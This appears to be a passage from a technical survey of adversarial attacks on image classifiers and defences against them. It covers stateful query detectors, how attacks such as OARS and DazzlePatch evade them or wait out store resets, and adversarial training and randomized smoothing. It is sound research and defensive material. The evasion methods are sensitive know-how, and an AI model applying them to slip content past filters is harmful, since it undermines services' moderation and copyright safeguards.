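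When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter, so that it also rejected queries less similar to earlier ones, every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and false alarms on about a million small images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. Square Attack still succeeded 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 when Blacklight and PIHA ran together.

For text, Blacklight similarly cut the success rate of a synonym-swapping attack from 100% to 0%, and a simple version of OARS brought it back to 78%. That version changed a fifth of the words on average, so some altered texts may have been easy to spot.

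### Detectors designed to resist this attack

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, tried to improve the features by training CLIP's image encoder further, so that two altered versions of one photograph get similar features even when the alterations are adversarial. When a query matches an earlier one, AdvQDet returns the earlier query's answer instead of rejecting the new query, so the attacker gets no new information about the classifier. Wang and colleagues report that it detected 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five, averaged over seven attacks and five datasets. An attacker may still notice the match, because two different images rarely get exactly the same scores.

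*Query Provenance Analysis* (QPA; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines groups of queries instead of pairs. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is very low, then adds up the similarities in each linked group and looks for unusually high totals. A small neural network then checks the shape of the group, because an attack tends to produce a cluster of test queries, then a step, then another cluster.

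Suppose a detector rejects queries with a similarity above 0.5, and an attacker has learned to stay at 0.4. The detector won't reject any single query. But after 30 queries, the similarities across the 29 links add up to 11.6, while two legitimate photographs that happen to look alike add up to only 0.4. In Li and colleagues' tests, OARS attacks succeeded 4% of the time against QPA, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA.

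A third detector, GWAD, tracks how the queries change rather than how similar they are. Ali, Azad and colleagues explain the method in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. GWAD subtracts each query from the next and computes the cosine of the angle between successive differences. A histogram of these cosines, ideally from 256 queries, is then fed to a classifier.

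For three unrelated photographs in a row, the cosine between the two successive differences is about −0.5, because the middle photograph enters both differences with opposite signs. The NES attack sends queries in opposite pairs, which give a cosine of about −0.71. Spacing the queries further apart doesn't change this value, so GWAD can recognize the attack even when the queries don't look alike.

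### The 2026 evaluation

Ali and colleagues, most of them at Birmingham City University, tested all three detectors in 2026. Earlier tests of GWAD had used only attacks that limit the ℓ2 length of the change. They ran the ordinary ℓ∞ Square Attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with up to 8,000 queries per image. At ε = 0.05, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of the images according to their table (99.4% according to their text), and GWAD caught only 0.7% of the queries. At ε = 0.01, it succeeded on 63.8%, and nearly all of the successful changes were also within the ℓ2 limit from GWAD's original tests.

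One possible reason is that three rejected squares in a row are separate changes to the same image, so they give a cosine of about −0.5, the same as three unrelated photographs.

QPA was also a weaker defence under an ℓ∞ budget. On 200 ImageNet photographs, Square Attack succeeded against it 1% of the time under an ℓ2 budget but 32.5% of the time under an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.05. A version of the attack that changed 150 squares at a time reached 59.5%.

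AdvQDet was harder to beat. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 4.5% of the photographs, always with its first query, which no stateful detector can compare with an earlier one from the same attack. Ali and colleagues therefore designed a new attack, DazzlePatch. It searches for changes to the centre of the photograph and surrounds the centre with a new, unrelated border in each query, so the queries look like different pictures. At the end it restores the original border, and the resulting photograph must fool the classifier.

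They also tried a simple countermeasure in which the service randomly crops and resizes each image. Cropping removes part of the borrowed border and exposes the centre that the queries share. The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet photographs on which each attack had succeeded so far, with up to 700 queries per run. In these runs, the Square Attack changes 170 squares at a time.

| Restarts | ε | Square Attack on AdvQDet | DazzlePatch on AdvQDet | DazzlePatch on AdvQDet with cropping |
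|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 15 | 0.07 | 31.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 21 | 0.09 | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

These totals are cumulative, and Ali and colleagues raised ε whenever progress stalled, so the 75.5% came from 22 attempts, not from one attack at ε = 0.09. Each restart also depends on the service having emptied its store since the previous attempt. If it does this daily, the whole series takes about three weeks.

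AdvQDet therefore remains an obstacle to an attacker with little time. Cropping helped, but it was not tested against an attack fully redesigned for it. When Ali and colleagues allowed 5,000 queries and used a smaller central patch, the success rate of a single run rose from 11% to 17%.

### Catching attackers and rejecting honest users

AdvQDet performed well but raised many false alarms on images that naturally look alike. Ali and colleagues tested it on German traffic signs and counted how often a sign of one kind matched a sign of another. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, 91% of the signs for a speed limit of 30 and 16% of the stop signs matched another kind. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut these rates to 32% and 0.5%, but signs for a limit of 80 still matched another kind 73% of the time. Because AdvQDet returns the earlier query's answer when it finds a match, a driver's camera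 could send a picture of one speed-limit sign and receive the label of another.

Video also causes false alarms. Li and colleagues, who designed QPA, sent frames from 100 face videos as harmless queries. Blacklight wrongly flagged 32% of the frames as attacks, PIHA 24%, and QPA 0.2%.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on how well a detector can both catch attacks and avoid false matches between honest inputs. They assume that the distance between two inputs' features is always between K_L and K_U times the distance between the inputs. Let M be the average distance between honest inputs, α the share of honest pairs that the detector wrongly matches, and τ the distance below which it reports a match.

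A large τ catches more attacks but matches more honest pairs. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average, shows that τ can't exceed K_U · M/(1 − α). An attacker's query escapes if the noise added to it is longer than τ/K_L. The share of attack queries caught is therefore at most

P(length of the noise ≤ (K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − α))

This ceiling falls when the attacker adds more noise and rises when the service accepts more false alarms. It can be far above what a detector achieves. For example, in a 224 by 224 colour image, noise of about 0.05 per value has a length of about 19. If two unrelated photographs typically differ by 0.3 per value, M is about 116, and the ceiling is almost 100%.

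Hooda and colleagues found that with both Blacklight and PIHA, catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and this trade-off got worse as the attacker added noise. The noise also made the attacker's gradient estimates less accurate.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the false-alarm rate is low, because most queries are not attacks. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day. The table uses Blacklight's false-alarm rates of 0.2% and 0.9%, and assumes that the detector catches 95% of attack queries at the lower rate and 99% at the higher one.

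| Attack queries per day | False-alarm rate | Attack queries caught | Honest queries rejected | Share of rejections that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 9,500 | 1,980 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 9,900 | 8,910 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 950 | 1,998 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 990 | 8,991 | 10% |

With 1,000 attack queries a day, the stricter setting catches 40 more of them but also rejects almost 7,000 more honest queries. Li and colleagues made attacks 1% of the traffic when they tested QPA, as in the first two rows. If a service had fewer attackers, a larger share of its alarms would be false.

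Banning accounts makes each false alarm more harmful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per query, a customer who sends 1,000 unrelated queries has about an 86% chance of setting off at least one alarm, if the alarms are independent.

### Following the scores over time

Lee, Fang and Chang try to reduce false alarms by also looking at the scores the classifier returns (*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, June 2026). Frames from a security camera may be nearly identical, but their scores should rise and fall without a pattern. In an attack, the score of the original class tends to drift downwards because each query builds on earlier answers.

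The detector groups similar queries using fingerprints like Blacklight's, but with more randomness so that an attacker can't easily learn what counts as similar. Once a group contains 15 queries, the detector takes the score for the first query's class from each answer and applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. It reports an attack if a pattern that strong would appear less than 2.5% of the time in a series without such dependence.

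In one test, the detector caught all 100 attack sequences on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It raised no alarm on 300 honest sequences of unrelated photographs, noisy copies of one image, or camera stills. On ImageNet, Blacklight falsely flagged 96 of the 100 camera sequences.

In a second test, Lee and colleagues hid attack queries among thousands of honest ones and reported a false positive rate of 6% on ImageNet. That figure is hard to interpret because they define the rate in one place as the share of honest queries that the detector flags, and in another as the share of flagged queries that are honest. Under the first definition, a service with a million honest queries a day would get 60,000 false alarms a day.

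Lee and colleagues tested OARS only against the first stage, the search for similar queries. Neither of the two attacks they adapted succeeded within 50,000 queries. They didn't test an attacker who tries to hide the drift, for example by mixing in similar queries that aren't part of the attacker's search. Scores from legitimate queries can also drift, for example when a camera films the same street at dusk.

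### Storage and resets

Storing a million images of 224 by 224 pixels would take about 150 GB, and Blacklight's designers needed 23 minutes to compare one new image with a million old ones. Blacklight instead stores a fingerprint of each image, made of 50 hashes of 32 bytes each, so the fingerprints of a million queries take 1.6 GB. Wang and colleagues estimate that AdvQDet would need about 95 GB for a million users with 100 queries each, or just under 1 kB per query. Lee and colleagues' detector used about 25 MB, but for sequences of only about 30,000 queries.

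A large service can therefore afford the disk space. Searching the store before every answer is harder, and the store can't grow forever. Blacklight and QPA both empty theirs about once a day, which lets a patient attacker stop at the first rejection and continue after the next reset.

The designers considered this delay long enough. Li and colleagues calculated that HopSkipJump, the fastest attack they tested on Blacklight, would take 1,092 days at about one query a day. The QPA estimate is 333 days, based on attacks that average 6,721 queries and make about 20 queries before each detection.

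Both estimates assume slow attacks. In the QPA tests, Square Attack needed an average of 346 queries on ImageNet and made about 18 before being detected, so it would take only 19 days. Against Blacklight, Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries on a ResNet-50, which an attacker who got one useful answer a day could make in about ten weeks. That is too slow for someone streaming a boxing match, but someone who wants to keep reusing one banned picture could wait that long.

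### Attacks that barely query

A detector that looks for repetition can't catch an attack that succeeds before it has made enough queries to show any. QPA examines only groups of more than 15 queries. The two OARS attacks that did best against it, with success rates of 20% and 18% on CIFAR-10, sometimes needed fewer than ten. Even Blacklight, which often reacts to the second query, can't stop a first query that happens to succeed. When Feng and colleagues combined Square Attack with random rotations and shifts, it succeeded against Blacklight on 33% of CIFAR-10 images, after an average of two queries.

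Substitute models make such early successes much more common. BASES fooled VGG-19 on 54% of images with its first query, and a detector that blocked every later query would not have prevented those successes. Training a substitute on the target's own answers can be detected, because the method Papernot and colleagues used sends slightly altered copies of earlier inputs. Hooda and colleagues mention a detector for this kind of copying that can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts. But a pure transfer attack gives a detector no earlier queries to compare, because it sends the target only the finished image. Feng and colleagues leave transfer attacks to other defences, such as training the classifier on adversarial examples made with several models.

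## Training the classifier to make fewer such mistakes

To stop an adversarial image that works on the first query, a company has to change the classifier so that it labels the image correctly. The company can train the classifier on adversarial examples, or have it classify many noisy copies of each input and choose the most common label.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has changed every example as harmfully as the budget allows:

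min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the weights, x an input, y its correct class, δ the attacker's change, L the loss, and E the average over the data. The inner maximization searches for the highest-loss input, and the outer minimization trains the classifier. Nobody can solve either part exactly for a neural network, so the program alternates between them. It attacks a batch of examples using the current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered batch, and repeats.

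The three-weight classifier can illustrate one such step, with ε = 0.5 and the input (1, 1, 1), whose correct label is A. The worst change gives (0.5, 1.5, 0.5), where the output is −0.25 and the loss is 0.83. The step that lowers this loss fastest adds a multiple of the altered input to the weights. With a learning rate of 0.5, the multiple is 0.28, and the weights change from 2, −1 and 0.5 to 2.14, −0.58 and 0.64 (leaving the bias at 0). The boundary's ℓ∞ distance from (1, 1, 1) increases from 0.43 to 0.66, so no change within ε reaches it.

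The same step brings the boundary closer to inputs on the other side. The input (0, 1, 0), which belongs to B, was 0.29 from the boundary and is now 0.17 away. Training on examples of B pushes the boundary back, and the final weights balance the two effects. If two examples of different classes are less than 2ε apart, no boundary can protect both.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used a typical recipe for CIFAR-10, which lets each colour value change by at most 8/255 (ε = 8/255). Their program starts with a random change to the image within that limit. It then takes ten steps, each moving every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any total change that exceeds the limit. After the ten steps, it updates the weights using a loss that also counts performance on the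 unaltered images. Each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### Accuracy under attack today

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Three of them use the classifier's gradients and the fourth is Square Attack. An image counts towards the attacked accuracy only if the classifier gets it right and all four attacks fail.

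The table gives the leading CIFAR-10 result with two reference points, and one result each for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The ImageNet result is from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Classifier | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
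| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | best on RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, which appears to be the highest so far. If it used the usual ε of 4/255, that would be a gain of half a point in almost two years.

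On the best CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack found adversarial examples for 21% of the images the network had classified correctly, compared with 100% on the ordinary network. AutoAttack uses the network's weights, so an attacker limited to queries should usually do worse, whatever the service returns. But 21% is still a lot if the attacker can choose among inputs. With ten suitable pictures, each as likely to be vulnerable as a random test image, there is about a 91% chance that at least one has an adversarial example within the budget.

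AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples, so the attacked accuracy is an upper limit. *MeanSparse* (2024) added a step to Bartoldson and colleagues' network that removes small variations in its internal features. This raised the network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the extra step lowered it to 73.10%, below the original network's accuracy. Another network on the leaderboard fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, in part because the testers restarted Square Attack 30 times. The largest gap is in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), where AutoAttack succeeded on at most 52% of CIFAR-100 images and an adaptive attack on more than 85%.

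### What robustness costs

On unaltered images, the best robust CIFAR-10 network makes about 13 times as many mistakes as the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5% accuracy. The leaderboard shows a gap in clean accuracy of only about one point, but it compares the robust network with a much smaller ordinary one.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust classifiers' clean accuracy averaged 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, 8.5 lower on ImageNet and 17.5 lower on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. When only exact matches are counted, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points and the other two barely change.

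Training a robust network also takes far more computing. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that it takes 3 to 30 times as long as training an ordinary one. Their network has a billion parameters, and they trained it on more than a billion images, using about 15 times the computing of the previous best robust ImageNet model. To limit the computing, they trained mostly on shrunken images with weak attacks of one or two steps, then finished with a short period of three-step attacks on larger images. They estimate that training would otherwise have taken 20 times as much computing. Once trained, though, the robust network uses the same amount of computing to answer a query as any other network of its size.

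### Whether more computing would solve it

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how accurate classifiers under attack could become with larger networks and more training data. They trained networks of eight sizes on generated images of varying number and quality, and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas predict that accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images levels off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

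To find out why accuracy would level off, three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong, and also got many wrong. If people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer showed the labelled class, and some clearly showed a different one. A budget of 8/255 can therefore change an image's true class, at least when the attack is aimed at a robust network. Excluding those 727 images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. Only three people judged the images, so the size of the correction is uncertain, but the original figure seems too low.

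Little has changed on CIFAR-10 since then. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. Some of the earlier progress may also be smaller than it appears. In *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025), Pan, Tang and colleagues found that the huge sets of generated training images contain near-copies of the test images. Training on the 1% of generated images most similar to the test set could give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

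*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric reason why the problem persists. The paper considers all the images that a network confidently assigns to one class, including images that look like noise to a person. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class vary in only about 20. A set that extends in nearly every dimension passes close to every image, so a small change to a photograph of a dog can make the network label it a cat. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, but even the most robust networks' sets had far more dimensions than real photographs do. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't yet provide a way to train a better network.

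### Voting over noisy copies

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a stronger attack may succeed where AutoAttack failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a defence that does give one. The service makes many copies of the input, adds independent normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. The random-noise defences against score-based attacks classify a single noisy copy and give no such guarantee.

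Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The vote then keeps the same winner for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. R is called the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

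The formula works because moving the input by a distance r also moves its cloud of noisy copies by r, and the new cloud still overlaps the old one. For any network, the new p_A after the move is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and the new p_B is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). In the example, both limits reach 0.5 at r = 0.64, so the winner can't change at any smaller distance.

The certificate is exact for the three-weight classifier because its boundary is flat, which is the worst case. With σ = 0.5, the classifier labels 90.5% of the noisy copies of (1, 1, 1) as A, so the formula gives a radius of 0.65, which is the point's ℓ2 distance to the boundary.

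The service can't know p_A exactly, so it has to estimate a safe lower value from a sample. If it classifies 1,000 copies and accepts a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong, about 930 of them have to get the label A before it can assume that p_A is at least 0.9. Even a unanimous vote supports only a limited radius. With σ = 0.5 and the same 0.1% risk, the radius is 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000 and 1.60 for 10,000. The service has to run the network once for each copy.

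If the original label is right, an attacker can't find an input within the certified radius that the vote gets wrong, however many queries they make, apart from that 0.1% chance. This guarantee applies to a vote over unlimited copies. Such a vote may be almost tied near the edge of the radius, so a service that samples 100 copies could return the wrong label by luck. The service can avoid most of these errors by declining to answer when the vote is close.

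The certified radii are small for photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label on 49% of ImageNet images for changes with an ℓ2 length below 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, moves each colour value by a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The target ℓ2 distance for the label-only attacks compared earlier was 10, 20 times as far.

### How many more queries an attacker needs

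There is little direct evidence on how robust training affects the number of queries an attack needs. Researchers usually fix a query budget and report how many images the attack fails on within that budget. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), for example, gives each attack 10,000 iterations or queries. Such tests do show that robust training protects many images from query attacks. Square Attack failed on most images in the tests on robust networks described earlier.

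We can't calculate from these results how many times more queries an attack needs after robust training. If an image has no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, more queries won't help. The successful attacks are on the images closest to the decision boundary, so their average query count could stay low even though the classifier has become much harder to attack. A useful study would compare the same images before and after robust training, and count the failures as well as the successes. An attacker with no fixed perturbation budget can also accept a larger change to the image, as label-only attacks do by design.

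### Changes the training didn't cover

Robust training protects best against the kind of change used in training. Wang and colleagues trained their ImageNet network only against ℓ∞ changes. It classified 71.0% of images correctly against those changes and 70.4% against changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 2. Accuracy fell to 46.7% against changes with an ℓ1 length (the sum of the sizes of all the changes) of up to 75, enough to push 75 colour values from one extreme to the other. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench under several distances and also found weaknesses that a test with one distance misses.

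Smoothing has the same limitation. Normally distributed noise certifies only an ℓ2 distance. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers a change of 0.64 to a single colour value, but it doesn't cover changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by 1/255, because that change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.5. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other kinds of noise that certify regions of other shapes.

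Someone streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter doesn't have to stay within any of these distances. Even a slight crop may change many pixels by far more than 8/255. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested 36 image models on changes that aren't limited to a small distance, such as masks, added objects and shifts in style. Attacks succeeded less often on models trained with more data. A company can also add crops, borders and filmed screens to the changes covered by the inner maximum, but it has to think of each one before the attacker does.
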